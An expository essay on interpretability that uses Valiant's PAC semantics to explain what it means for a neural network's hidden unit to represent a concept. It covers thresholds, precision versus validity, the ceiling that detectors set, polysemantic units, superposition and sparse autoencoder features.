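# What Hidden Units of Learned Networks Represent: Meaning Relative to Feature Detectors and Inputs

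## Hidden units, feature detectors and the question of what a unit says

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a category or a next word, through many small arithmetic steps. Each unit, or neuron, carries out one of these steps. Most units sit between the input and the output and are called hidden units. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, and its papers contain many statements such as "this unit represents dogs" or "this unit detects French text". People use such statements to explain why a network gave a particular answer, and some hope to use them to judge whether a network is safe to rely on.

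It is less clear what would make one of these statements true. Researchers use "represents" to make claims of very different strength, and two of them can agree about everything a unit does and still disagree about its label. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant (1998) proposed an exact meaning for the word in *A Neuroidal Architecture for Cognitive Computation*. Understanding it requires a few concepts from neural networks and learning theory.

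### How a unit computes, and when it fires

A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The course notes *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) give an example with incoming values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which produce a sum of 0.666. The fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit outputs 0.666. A neighbouring unit receives the same values but has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is well below zero, so it outputs zero.

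Units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer computes its values from the layer below. A textbook chapter, artint.info's *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks*, treats a layer as a function from one list of numbers to another and a unit as one entry in the resulting list. The last layer is the output layer, and the ones before it are hidden layers. A unit usually has a bias, a constant added to its sum. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, note that a bias is equivalent to a threshold of the opposite sign. With a bias of −3, for example, the inputs must contribute 3 to bring the total to zero.

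To say that a unit "fires" is to turn its number into a yes or a no. In Valiant's architecture the yes or no comes built in, because his units are linear threshold gates. Such a gate outputs 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

and 0 otherwise, where the x's are the incoming values, the w's the weights and θ the threshold. Hidden units in present networks mostly output a graded number, so somebody has to pick a cut-off. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, set it separately for each unit in an image network, at the level that the unit exceeds in only 1% of all positions in all images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the top 5% in their simulations. Neither percentage is a fact about the network. A different cut-off gives a different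 set of inputs on which the unit fires, and possibly a different best label, so a claim about what a unit represents is incomplete until it includes the threshold.

### Why a hidden unit has no stated meaning

The people who train a network decide what its output units mean. The artint.info chapter describes a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 784 input units (one per pixel), 512 hidden units and ten output units, one for each digit. Nobody assigns meanings to the hidden units; training adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. An earlier artint.info chapter, *7 Supervised Machine Learning*, describes hidden units as features that are "never directly observed, but are useful for prediction".

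Rumelhart and colleagues defined a hidden unit as one whose state the task does not specify. They contrasted hidden units with the "feature analysers" of the perceptron, an older kind of network. Feature analysers also sit between input and output, but a person fixes their incoming connections by hand, so they do not learn representations.

Their best-known demonstration used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Given a person and a relationship (Colin, has-aunt), the network had to produce the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as Italian or as a grandparent. After training on 100 of the 104 true triples of person, relationship and relative, the network also completed the other four. Rumelhart and colleagues then examined the six hidden units that received input from the person units.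 The weights of one unit mostly separated the English from the Italians, those of another separated people by generation, and those of a third separated them by branch of the family.

Bau and colleagues found something similar at a much larger scale. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, including airfields, hangars and runways. It had no label for airplanes, and pictures of runways often have no airplane in them. Unit 150 nevertheless responded far more strongly to airplanes than to other things. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on photographs from ImageNet, a separate collection sorted by object, and classified a photograph as an airplane whenever the unit's peak value exceeded 23.4. This rule distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else). They call unit 150 an airplane detector.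 That seems a fair description, but the rule still makes plenty of mistakes, and the phrase does not indicate how many a detector may make.

Small networks are not always easier to interpret. The artint.info chapter uses a function of three on/off inputs, with only eight possible combinations, that returns y if x is on and z otherwise. A person can build it from two hidden units, one that is active when x and y are both on and one that is active when x is off and z is on. Training the same architecture from random weights gave a network that was accurate to within 1% but had different hidden units. One was practically zero when x was off and z was on, and positive in every other case. This is the reverse of the second handmade unit, and the output layer compensated by subtracting it. The other was large when x and y were both on, but also had small positive values in some other cases. Another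 training run can produce quite different weights.

### Detectors, inputs and concepts

A hidden unit has no built-in label, so any label has to come from comparing its firing with something outside the network. That comparison depends on which inputs reach the network.

A feature detector is a fixed procedure that turns the outside scene into one of the values a system receives. In the digit recogniser, each detector reads the brightness of one pixel. Valiant allows much richer detectors, such as one that fires when an image contains an elephant. Training can change the weights of the units above the detectors but not the detectors themselves. If the detectors drop some aspect of the scene, no unit above them can recover it.

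In this account, an input is one complete combination of detector values, and the input distribution D gives the probability of each input. D represents the outside world, but only as far as the detectors register it. Moving a camera from a park gate to a barn, for example, changes D but not the set of possible inputs.

Most people think of a concept as a word or phrase, such as "dog" or "plural noun". A unit is a function from inputs to numbers, so it cannot be compared directly with a word. The theory therefore represents the concept as a function too. For each input, this function gives 1 if the described property is present, 0 if it is absent, or a number in between for how probably it is present. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Over these pictures, "dog" becomes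 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and "pet" becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. A unit that fires only on the first three pictures also gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and it can be compared with each word entry by entry.

Researchers take the numbers in such a list from a labelled dataset, another model's estimates, or human raters. With raters, an entry can be the fraction who thought the property was present. Each source settles questions that the word alone leaves open, such as whether a stuffed toy counts as a dog. Values between 0 and 1 are also useful when two scenes, one with a dog and one without, set every detector to the same value. The system then has the same input for both scenes, so the most a concept can give for that input is the probability that the scene that produced it contains a dog.

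### Learning from random examples

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced the idea of judging a rule by how it does on D, and founded what researchers now call probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner must produce a rule for recognising an unknown concept from examples drawn at random from D, a distribution that it does not know and that can have any shape. The definition allows two kinds of failure. The learner only has to succeed with high probability ("probably"), because the sample may be unlucky (every dog in it might be a poodle, for example). The rule may also be wrong on a small fraction of inputs drawn from D ("approximately correct"), because even a good sample will lack some rare cases. The learner must finish in a feasible number of steps, one that grows only polynomially as the demands on probability and accuracy get stricter.

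Valiant's original version differed slightly from this outline. He gave the learner random positive examples and, in some cases, an oracle that could classify inputs the learner chose, and he did not allow the learned rule to produce false positives. He also described a variant that allowed both false positives and false negatives, which is the one that matters for labels.

His example of an urn of marbles shows why rare cases do so little harm. Suppose the marbles come in a known number of types, in unknown proportions. A large enough random sample will almost certainly include the types that make up all but 1% of the urn. The sample may miss some rare types, but those will seldom turn up in later draws either. This reasoning only works if the later draws come from the same urn, so a PAC guarantee doesn't cover inputs from anywhere else.

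A learner looks for a function that matches a given concept. Yan and colleagues observe that labelling a unit is roughly the reverse, since the labeller already has the function and looks for the concept.

### The dog unit

In a hypothetical network, a unit takes input from three feature detectors, one for fur, one for four legs and one for a lead. Each detector outputs 1 when its feature is in the scene and 0 otherwise. The unit has weight 1 on each detector and threshold 3, so it fires only when all three features are present. This is Valiant's way of making a logical AND from a threshold gate, in which each of r inputs has weight 1 and the threshold is r. With a threshold of 1, the same gate is an OR. Training on some unrelated task produced these weights, and nobody ever gave the network a label for dogs. A researcher looks at scenes on which the unit fires and proposes the label "a dog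 is present".

The mechanism is completely known. The unit fires on one of the eight possible combinations of detector values. But the label is about dogs, and none of the detectors detects dogs, so knowing the mechanism is not enough to determine whether the label is true.

One could require the label to hold without exception, so that there is a dog in every situation in which the unit fires. Valiant points out that in the logical tradition of AI, "P implies Q" covers all situations in which P holds. Under this requirement, a single goat on a lead refutes the label. Adding a detector for hooves would exclude the goat but not a cat on a lead. Someone would also need a definition of "dog" that decides every odd case in advance. If the unit must also fire whenever there is a dog, then any dog off its lead refutes the label. By this strict standard, "airplane" is false of unit 150, and probably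 not many published labels would be true.

The weaker claim that furry, four-legged things on leads are usually dogs may be true, but it needs a collection to count over. All conceivable scenes will not do, since nobody knows how to count them. All the animals on leads in the world would be a definite collection, and it would include many goats, calves and ponies. However, no one can draw a fair sample from it, and there is no reason why the worldwide proportion of dogs should match the proportion in the inputs this particular system receives.

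A narrower claim is that the label is usually true where the system is used. For fixed detectors, a fixed unit and an input distribution D, this means that a dog is very probably present when a random input from D makes the unit fire. The claim is likely to be true at the gate of a city park. It is likely to be false at a livestock show, where children lead goats and calves around a ring, even though the weights and threshold are the same. A single goat visiting the park refutes the claim that the label is always true, but barely affects the claim that it is usually true there. At the show, the local claim fails even if the label is usually true in the world at large. Someone can check the local claim by standing at the gate and looking at what is there when the unit fires.

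The drawback of this reading is that a label no longer describes the unit alone, so a person who has only the weights cannot tell whether it is true. But leaving the "here" unstated can do harm. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model that diagnoses pneumonia using a neuron labelled "lung opacity", when the neuron actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If most of that hospital's patients do have opaque lungs, the label will pass a test on its images and will even be true of them. A doctor at another hospital who reads only "lung opacity" cannot know that the label is a claim about the first hospital's images. Valiant's own proposal, PAC semantics, uses the "usually here" reading and includes the system and its environment in the claim.

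## PAC semantics: a unit's meaning as a claim about one system in one environment

Valiant developed PAC semantics for machines that would hold large amounts of commonsense knowledge, some learned from examples and some programmed. He argued that such a machine needs a semantics because its internal symbols have to relate to some reality beyond themselves. Formal logic provides that relation, but Valiant thought it was poorly suited to the errors, changes and uncertainty the machine would encounter, so he based his semantics on the theory of learning instead.

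### From detector readings to a probability

The construction begins with the set X of all combinations of values that the system's detectors can produce. For the dog unit, X has eight members. In most systems, X is too large to list. If each of the 784 pixels in the digit recogniser could only be black or white, X would have 2⁷⁸⁴ members, a number with 237 digits.

The second ingredient is the input distribution D. Valiant allows the world behind D to be arbitrarily complex and requires only that it stay fixed.

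P and Q are two functions that each take a member of X and return yes or no. A fixed algorithm or circuit inside the system computes each of them, so P and Q could be two units. The relation between them is typically that if a random input from D satisfies P, it also satisfies Q with a certain probability, written Pr(Q | P).

Nobody can find this probability by inspecting the system. At best, Valiant writes, one knows with a certain confidence that it lies in some range. A complete claim might therefore be that between 87% and 93% of the inputs that satisfy P also satisfy Q, where the method for finding the range gives a wrong one at most one time in twenty. The roughly 90% figure describes the system in its environment, so observing more inputs will not raise it towards 100%. The one-in-twenty chance of error allows for an unlucky sample, and a larger sample can reduce that chance or narrow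 the range.

Extra effort in labeling a finished unit only gives a more exact estimate of how often the label fails, because labeling does not change the unit. *Knowledge Infusion* (Valiant, 2008) bounds a reasoning system's errors by the inverse of the effort put into learning, but that bound applies to a system that can still improve its rules.

The units need not behave randomly. In Valiant's architecture they are mostly deterministic, meaning that the same detector values always make the same units fire. The probabilities come from the complexity of the world and the system's uncertain contact with it. Valiant also considered units with a probabilistic interpretation but left them out, partly because they seemed harder to learn.

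Valiant's example of a programmed rule, "grass ⇒ green", helps to distinguish a fact about wiring from a fact about the environment. A programmer can install this rule by making the weight from the grass node to the green node larger than the green node's threshold. The green node then fires whenever the grass node does, for every member of X and whatever D is, as long as no other connection subtracts from the sum. But the grass in the environment may still be brown, for example after a dry summer. Valiant treats the rules that people give to a system as working hypotheses, which the system should test against inputs from D. Such a test would need some other indication of green, such as a colour detector, because the wired node fires whenever the grass node does, even if the grass is brown.

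### Complete states of the world

Valiant contrasts his semantics with the situation calculus of John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, a logical language for reasoning about a changing world. A situation in this calculus is the complete state of the world, so "P ⇒ Q", read strictly, is a claim about the whole universe. Valiant objects that such a claim is hard to rate by degree of accuracy, because a rule with one exception in a million is as false as one that fails half the time. PAC semantics also doesn't need authoritative definitions of P and Q, since P is whatever function the circuit computes.

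Grading rules matters because people rely on many rules that are not strictly true. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (Juba, 2012) gives the example of frame axioms, which programmers use to describe planning problems in logic. Under a frame axiom, nothing changes unless an action changes it. In a real building, a draught can shut a door that nobody touched, but a robot that assumes untouched doors stay put will mostly do well.

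Terwijn (2005), in *Probabilistic Logic and Induction*, traces the difficulty with universal claims to the sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who pointed out that a universal statement about the world requires examining every instance. Terwijn keeps the language of logic but changes the meaning of "for all". In his system, "for all x, φ(x)" is true when a random x from D satisfies φ with probability at least 1−ε, where ε is a small allowance for error. "There is an x" keeps its ordinary meaning. So "everything that fires the unit is a dog" and "there is a goat that fires the unit" can both be true. Logicians call a system that tolerates such pairs paraconsistent. This is close to how people use labels, since someone who has seen the goat may still call the unit a dog detector without being confused.

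### Relative to the senses and to the circuits

Valiant's claims are relative to what the system can sense, because P and Q take only detector values as input. If an engineer adds a hoof detector at the park gate, X grows from eight members to sixteen and D becomes a distribution over those sixteen. The same animals walk past, but all claims about the system now concern a different set of inputs.

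These claims also depend on what the system computes. Suppose two systems at the same park gate have the same three detectors, for fur, four legs and a lead, and each has a unit that its builder named "dog". One unit has threshold 3, so it fires only when all three detectors are on. The other has threshold 2, so fur and four legs are enough. "If the dog unit fires, the lead detector is on" holds without exception in the first system but fails in the second for every furry, four-legged animal off its lead. These results are consistent because "dog" names a different function in each system.

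Valiant applies the same idea to names of individuals. His architecture has internal objects, such as a₃, and a predicate that can hold of them, so Shakespeare(a₃) expresses that a₃ has the attributes of Shakespeare. The internal objects are artifacts of the system, and neither they nor the predicate refers directly to the playwright, as a name would in ordinary logic. Any connection to him depends on the detectors and the inputs that reach them.

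In *Robust logics* (2000), Valiant presents this relativity as a remedy for a practical problem. Outside mathematics, large programmed systems tend to be brittle because nobody can guarantee that all their programmers use a predicate name in the same way. He proposes that the system instead learn its rules from the environment, relative to whatever programs it already has for recognising basic relations. His example is learning to recognise an arch of wooden blocks, given recognisers for relations such as "on top of" and "above". If the "on top of" recogniser also accepts blocks that merely lean on each other, the system will learn a rule for arches that suits this recogniser, and the rule may work well even though the name "on top of" is slightly wrong. The system can thus acquire statements that are approximately consistent with one another and with the world, without a programmer who oversees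 everything.

### Claims that someone can check

PAC semantics admits only claims that the system can verify empirically, with a feasible amount of computation, while it operates in the world. The system observes one input at a time and never sees D as a whole. To check a claim about two units, it computes P on each input and, if P is satisfied, computes Q and records the result. The estimate is the share of recorded inputs that satisfy Q. Each step requires at most one run of each of the two circuits, regardless of the size of X.

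Juba calls the problem trivial when every relevant value is visible, because the proportion of sampled inputs on which a statement is true is then, with high probability, a good estimate of how often it is true on D. With no sample and no knowledge of D, one can guarantee only statements that are true of every input in X, because D might put all its probability on an input where the statement fails. Someone who knows only the dog unit's weights can therefore guarantee that the lead detector is on whenever the unit fires, but can't guarantee anything about dogs.

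Real observations often have gaps, and some claims can be checked in spite of them. Rader, Mocanu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic*, describe a fitness watch that computes a stress level from heart rate and blood oxygen:

stress = heart rate − 5 × (oxygen − 90)

The claim to check is that the stress level exceeds 50 on at least 60% of readings. In the example, the watch has three readings. One clearly supports the claim. Another has a heart rate of 92 and an oxygen level of 99%, which gives a stress level of 47, so it counts against the claim. The third has no oxygen value, but its heart rate is so high that the stress level exceeds 50 whatever the oxygen level was. Two of the three readings therefore support the claim, which is more than 60%, so the program accepts it. Three readings are far too few for any confidence, but the procedure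 is the same for three thousand.

### Validity, and three ways to read a label

Later work on PAC semantics mostly uses a definition that measures how often a whole statement is true, which Rader and colleagues credit to Valiant's paper of 2000. Let R be a function that returns 1 when the statement is true of an input x and 0 when it is false. In Juba's wording R is (1−ε)-valid if

Pr[R(x) = 1] ≥ 1 − ε

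for x drawn at random from D. If ε is 0, the statement is perfectly valid. Even then it may have exceptions, provided that they have probability zero under D.

Juba introduces the definition for learned rules that predict one attribute of an example from the others, but he adds that R can be any statement, learned or not. The definition can therefore apply to labels, but it does not settle which statement a label stands for. "This unit represents dogs" could mean at least three things, which give different numbers.

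Suppose that scenes at the gate of the city park have the following probabilities.

| | Dog present | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Unit does not fire | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The 0.02 in the top row is for goats and cats on leads, and the 0.02 below the dogs is for dogs off leads.

On the conditional reading, the label is a claim about the scenes in which the unit fires. These scenes have a total probability of 0.20, and those that also contain a dog have a probability of 0.18. The probability that a dog is present when the unit fires is therefore 0.18/0.20 = 0.90, which is the unit's precision. Its recall is the probability that it fires when a dog is present, which also happens to be 0.18/0.20 = 0.90.

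On the implication reading, the label is the statement "if the unit fires, a dog is present", and its validity is how often that statement is true over all scenes. Terwijn follows the usual convention in logic, by which "φ implies ψ" means "not φ, or ψ". The statement is then false only when the unit fires and there is no dog. It is true in the rest of the table, including all the scenes in which the unit doesn't fire, so it is 0.98-valid.

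The equivalence reading takes the label to mean "the unit fires exactly when a dog is present", which makes the off-lead dogs errors as well. The unit and the label agree with probability 0.18 + 0.78 = 0.96, so this statement is 0.96-valid.

Valiant himself moved between these forms. His 1998 report describes the relation between P and Q as a conditional probability. *Robust logics* uses an approximate equivalence inside a rule, which Cheng (2018), in *AI Reasoning Systems*, writes as

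Q(A) ⇒ [f(R₁, …, Rₗ) ≡ R₀]

Q(A) is a condition on the objects in the scene, R₁ to Rₗ are relations the system can already recognise, and R₀ is the relation to predict. The system learns the function f, which could be a linear threshold function. An input here is a list of truth values for the relations. With three blocks and two relations on pairs of blocks, the list has 18 entries, nine for each relation (counting a block paired with itself). For the arch, the rule might be that if the objects are three blocks, then f is true exactly when they form an arch. Cheng computes the error of such a rule under D by adding both kinds of mistake, arches that f misses and heaps of blocks that f accepts.

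An equivalence suits a system that has to give an answer about every scene, since it needs to know what to conclude when f is false as well as when it is true. People who label units often want only the implication from f to the label. For example, it can be useful to know that there is probably a dog when a unit fires, even if the unit misses most dogs.

### The trouble with rare units

A validity of 0.98 and a precision of 0.90 can describe the same unit on the same scenes, though the validity sounds better. The gap between them grows as units fire less often, until validity carries almost no information.

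Suppose another unit in the same network fires on only 0.1% of scenes, and we label it "volcano". The implication "if the unit fires, a volcano is present" can fail only when the unit fires, so it is at least 0.999-valid, even though no scene at the gate has ever included a volcano. The labels "teapot" and "solar eclipse" would also be at least 0.999-valid. All three labels have higher validity than "dog" has for the dog unit, although "dog" was a reasonably good label.

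The two measures have a simple relation:

Pr(implication fails) = Pr(unit fires) × (1 − precision)

For the dog unit this is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. It follows that if an implication is (1−ε)-valid, its precision is at least 1 − ε/Pr(unit fires), so the less often a unit fires, the stricter the validity requirement must be to guarantee the same precision. For a unit that fires on 20% of inputs, ε = 0.02 guarantees a precision of at least 0.90. For a unit that fires on 0.1% of inputs, the same guarantee needs ε = 0.0001, so the implication must be 0.9999-valid.

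This case is common for hidden units, because researchers often choose thresholds that make them fire rarely. With the 1% threshold that Bau and colleagues used, every implication from a firing unit is at least 0.99-valid over image positions, whatever the unit detects. The top 5% threshold that Yan and colleagues used guarantees at least 0.95-validity.

An equivalence gives some protection, but only when the concept is common. If dogs appear in 20% of scenes, a unit that fires on 0.1% of them misses nearly all the dogs, and "fires exactly when a dog is present" is at most 0.801-valid. But suppose the label is "flamingo" and flamingos also appear in 0.1% of scenes. Then the unit could never fire when a flamingo is present, and the equivalence would still be 0.998-valid. For a unit that never fires, it would be 0.999-valid. In his report, Valiant introduces the problem of conflicts between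 nodes with an example in which each node is correct on 99% of inputs. If a concept is present in only 1% of inputs, a node can be correct that often by never firing.

Labels for hidden units therefore need the conditional reading, which Valiant also used in 1998. It ignores scenes in which the unit is silent, so they cannot raise the score. Under this reading, the volcano label has a precision of zero. If a unit never fires on D, its precision is undefined, which seems right because the unit provides no evidence. Under (1−ε)-validity, every implication from that unit would be perfectly valid. (1−ε)-validity is still useful for combining statements, because the sum of their failure probabilities on the same D is an upper bound on the probability that at least one of them fails.

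Precision also has to be compared with how often the labeled thing appears. The dog unit's precision of 0.90 is informative because only 20% of scenes at the gate contain a dog. In a place where 90% of scenes contain one, a unit that fired at random would have the same precision. More than one label can also be true of the same unit. Every scene with a dog contains an animal, so "animal" has at least as high a precision for the dog unit as "dog" does. PAC semantics gives the claim for each label an exact meaning, but it does not select one label as the meaning of the unit.

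### Units that nobody trained towards a concept

A hidden unit in a current network can take the place of P without any change to the definitions, because with a stated threshold the unit is a fixed function from X to yes or no. This holds however many layers lie beneath the unit and however its weights were set.

The hidden units of a learned network lack the intention behind Valiant's circuit units. Each circuit unit is a single layer of linear threshold gates, with no hidden layer, and Valiant intends each gate to recognise some predicate. He also envisages training each circuit unit separately, with direct access to its outputs, so that the trainer can train each output towards the desired behaviour. Each gate therefore has its name before training, and a PAC claim is then about how well the training worked.

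Valiant knew that an outside teacher cannot reach the separate components of a brain, but this was one of the biological constraints he chose to drop. End-to-end training brings back a similar constraint. Researchers can read and alter any hidden unit, but training adjusts all the layers together using a single error signal that concerns only the network's output. Valiant also wrote in 1998 that nobody knew a general and effective way to find new compound features that are particularly useful for a task. Unit 150, the airplane detector, looks like a feature of this kind that was produced by training and named afterwards.

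An error means something different when a unit is labelled only after training. If a gate trained to recognise dogs fires at a goat, the gate has made a mistake, but if a hidden unit later labelled "dog" does the same, the label may be wrong, and "animal on a lead" might be better. The rate of disagreement could be the same in both cases, but it measures how far the unit is from its goal only in the case of the trained gate.

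Valiant points out that when circuit units are trained in sequence, errors in one do not necessarily carry over to the next, because the later unit learns from the earlier one's actual outputs. A gate for "someone is walking a dog", for example, could learn to discount the goats if it also had input from a hoof detector. It would then be accurate even though the "dog" gate below it was not. So even in Valiant's architecture, a unit can be useful to the network without having an accurate label, and a network's good performance is weak evidence that its units are labeled accurately.

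### The label comes from outside

A label differs from Valiant's typical claim in another way. When P and Q are both units, the detector values determine both, so the claim requires only a distribution over X. But no unit computes "a dog is present". An annotator decides that by looking at the scene, and can see things that the detectors do not register.

The park example cannot be stated with a distribution over X alone. The dog unit fires on only one member of X, so if "dog" were a yes-or-no function on X, the unit's precision would be either 1 or 0. The precision is 0.90 because a labrador and a goat can produce the same three readings. D assigns probability 0.20 to this combination of readings but does not determine how it splits into 0.18 with a dog and 0.02 without.

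The claim therefore needs a distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is the input and y is the annotator's label for the scene that produced it. For the combination on which the unit fires, the probability of the pair with a dog is

Pr(x, dog) = Pr(x) × Pr(dog | x) = 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18

The definition of validity can easily accommodate this. In Juba's version, an example is a string of n bits, and the attribute to predict is one of those bits. A scene at the park gate becomes a string of four bits, for fur, four legs, a lead and a dog. The unit takes the first three as inputs. The implication is that if those three are all 1, so is the fourth. This implication has a definite validity under the distribution over four-bit strings.

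The extra bit matters more in practice. Valiant wanted the system to verify claims by itself as it operates, but the system at the gate never receives the fourth bit. A researcher has to collect it, so checking a label now requires people to spend time looking at the scenes, or a model that replaces them and introduces its own errors. The annotator's standards also become part of the claim. Suppose that half of the scenes in which the unit fires without a dog show a neighbour's wolf hybrid on its lead. An annotator who counts the animal as a dog moves 0.01 from one cell of the table to another, which raises the unit's precision to 0.95 on the same inputs.

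## What the detectors can tell apart, and what counts as a unit

If two scenes give every detector the same reading, no later unit can tell them apart, however many layers the network has and however long it is trained. At the park gate, for example, a labrador and a goat on leads produce the same detector readings. Each unit in the first layer computes its value from those readings alone, so it has the same value for both animals. Each later layer receives only the values from the layer before it, so its units also have the same values for both animals, all the way to the output.

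### A ceiling on precision

All the scenes in which the dog unit fires share one combination of readings, and 90% of them contain a dog. Any other unit on those detectors must fire in all of these scenes or in none, so no unit can have a precision above 0.90 among them. If a unit fires on several combinations, its precision is the average of their separate dog rates, weighted by how often each combination occurs. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so

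precision ≤ the largest Pr(dog | x) among the inputs x on which the unit fires.

Suppose that fur and four legs without a lead occur in another 10% of scenes, and that a fifth of these contain a dog and the rest contain cats or squirrels. A unit that doesn't use the lead detector fires on both combinations. It fires on every scene with a dog, so its recall is 1, but its precision is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67.

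The way to raise the dog unit's precision above 0.90 on the original scenes is to add a detector. Suppose the unit fires without a dog in 0.02 of scenes, 0.015 with goats and 0.005 with cats. With a hoof detector added at a weight of −1, the unit no longer fires at goats but still fires at cats, and its precision rises to 0.18/0.185, or about 0.97.

The same limit applies to a network's outputs. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, notes that the best possible predictor depends only on the penalty for each kind of mistake and the probability of each answer given the input. If all mistakes carry the same penalty, the best predictor gives the most probable answer for each input. For fur, four legs and a lead, that answer is "dog", which is wrong one time in ten. Freiesleben thinks neural networks come close to this optimum in many settings,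 based on their practical success, but says theoretical guarantees are lacking. He adds that the optimum is undefined on inputs with probability zero.

In an ordinary image network, the pixels usually set a high ceiling on how well a unit can track a label. Two photographs hardly ever match in every pixel, and you can usually tell from a photograph whether it shows a dog. The ceiling matters more for labels such as "vaccinated dog", because a photograph rarely shows whether a dog has been vaccinated.

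### The detectors of a deep unit

The detectors for a unit in the tenth layer of a network can be either the pixels or the units of the ninth layer. Valiant's account permits both, since a detector can be any fixed procedure. If the detectors are the pixels, the unit's function includes all ten layers of computation, and D is a distribution over photographs. If they are the ninth-layer units, the function is one weighted sum and a threshold, and D is the distribution of ninth-layer values that the photographs produce.

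If the lower layers stay fixed, both choices give the same precision, because the unit fires in the same scenes. But the maximum precision may be lower for the ninth layer. A ReLU outputs zero whether its sum is −1 or −100, so the layers discard some differences, and two photographs with different pixels can produce the same ninth-layer values.

The choice of detectors also affects whether a mistake counts as the system's own. Suppose a ninth-layer unit for "four legs" also fires at tables. This is an error inside the system if the detectors are the pixels, but if they are the ninth-layer units, it is part of the tenth-layer unit's environment, like a faulty camera. Treating the ninth-layer units as detectors also changes which guarantees hold for every member of X, because X then includes patterns of ninth-layer values that no photograph can produce.

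### Units that fire for several things

Many hidden units are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated concepts. Freiesleben shows a well-known case from an image network, where the pictures that most strongly activate one unit seem to contain cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. If each of these accounted for a third of the unit's firing, each label would have a precision of about 0.33. The label "cat head, car front or bee body" would have a precision near 1. PAC semantics allows this label because a concept can be any function of the scene, but the label is not very helpful.

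Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends partly on the list of concepts used to describe it. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, mention neurons that respond both to images of spiders and to the written name "Spider-Man". They treat these as unrelated concepts, but someone whose list included "spider-themed" would count only one concept.

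The usual explanation for polysemantic units is the superposition hypothesis. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that is either present or absent, whether or not people have a word for it. The hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of values across a whole layer. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, write this as

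a(x) = φ₁f₁(x) + φ₂f₂(x) + … + φₘfₘ(x)

Here a(x) is the list of the layer's values on input x, fₖ(x) is 1 if feature k is present and 0 if it is absent, and φₖ is the pattern for feature k. The layer has fewer than m neurons, so the patterns overlap. The overlap does little harm if only a few features are present at a time, but each neuron is part of many patterns, so it looks polysemantic.

### Directions

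If features are patterns across a layer, it may be better to label directions than single neurons. The value of a direction is a sum of the neurons' values, each multiplied by a chosen weight. A unit in the next layer computes this kind of sum before its ReLU, so a direction is in effect a unit that the network could have had. With a stated threshold, it fits into PAC semantics like any other unit.

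Hänni and colleagues define what it takes for a layer to represent features in this way. The features are ε-linearly represented if each feature k has a list of read-off weights rₖ such that

|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε for every x in X

The dot stands for the weighted sum, which can include a constant, and X is the set of allowed inputs. So the reading must be close to 1 whenever the feature is present and close to 0 whenever it is absent.

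An example with three features and two neurons, whose values may be negative, shows how the accuracy of the readings depends on X. The features have the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced in direction. If at most one feature is ever present, the best read-off weights keep every reading within 1/6 of the correct value. If two can be present together, the worst error rises to 1/3. If all three are present, their patterns cancel and both neurons are at zero, just as when no feature is present. No reading can distinguish these two inputs, for the same reason that no unit at the gate can distinguish the labrador from the goat. If X includes both inputs, the worst error is 1/2, the same as from always guessing 1/2.

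The same patterns can represent three features for one set of inputs but not for another. Hänni and colleagues limit X to sparse inputs, in which at most a small number s of features are present. Their definition allows no exceptions within that set, which makes it closer to ordinary logic than to PAC semantics. Earlier work on superposition used a looser definition, which requires only that the error be small on average. An input with all three features would hardly matter under that definition if it occurred one time in a million, so whether the definition is met depends on D as well as on X.

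Hänni and colleagues require ε-linearity because it lets the next layers compute "feature 1 and feature 2". A much weaker condition would require only that some threshold on a direction separate the inputs with the feature from those without it. The gap between the two groups could then be arbitrarily small, and the next layers might be unable to compute even this simple combination.

Their main example is a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features. With 1,000 features, using one neuron for each pair would take 499,500 neurons. In their construction, each neuron instead receives a small random subset of the features and is active when at least two of them are present. To read the AND of two particular features, one averages all the neurons that receive both. For sparse inputs and a fixed error, the number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features.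 An accurate label for one of these neurons would be something like "at least two of the following forty features", but the average over all the neurons that receive a given pair can be labeled accurately as the AND of that pair.

They also prove that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights will almost certainly represent all these ANDs on sparse inputs. Finding a direction that tracks a feature therefore doesn't show that the network has learned that feature, since the direction may be there simply because the layer is wide.

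### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is one way to search for directions without naming the features first. It is a second network that converts a layer's values into a longer list with only a few active entries, then tries to rebuild the original values from that list. Researchers treat each entry as a unit, usually call it a feature, and label it. A layer of 768 neurons might have 6,144 such features. The limit on precision still applies because the autoencoder receives only the layer's values.

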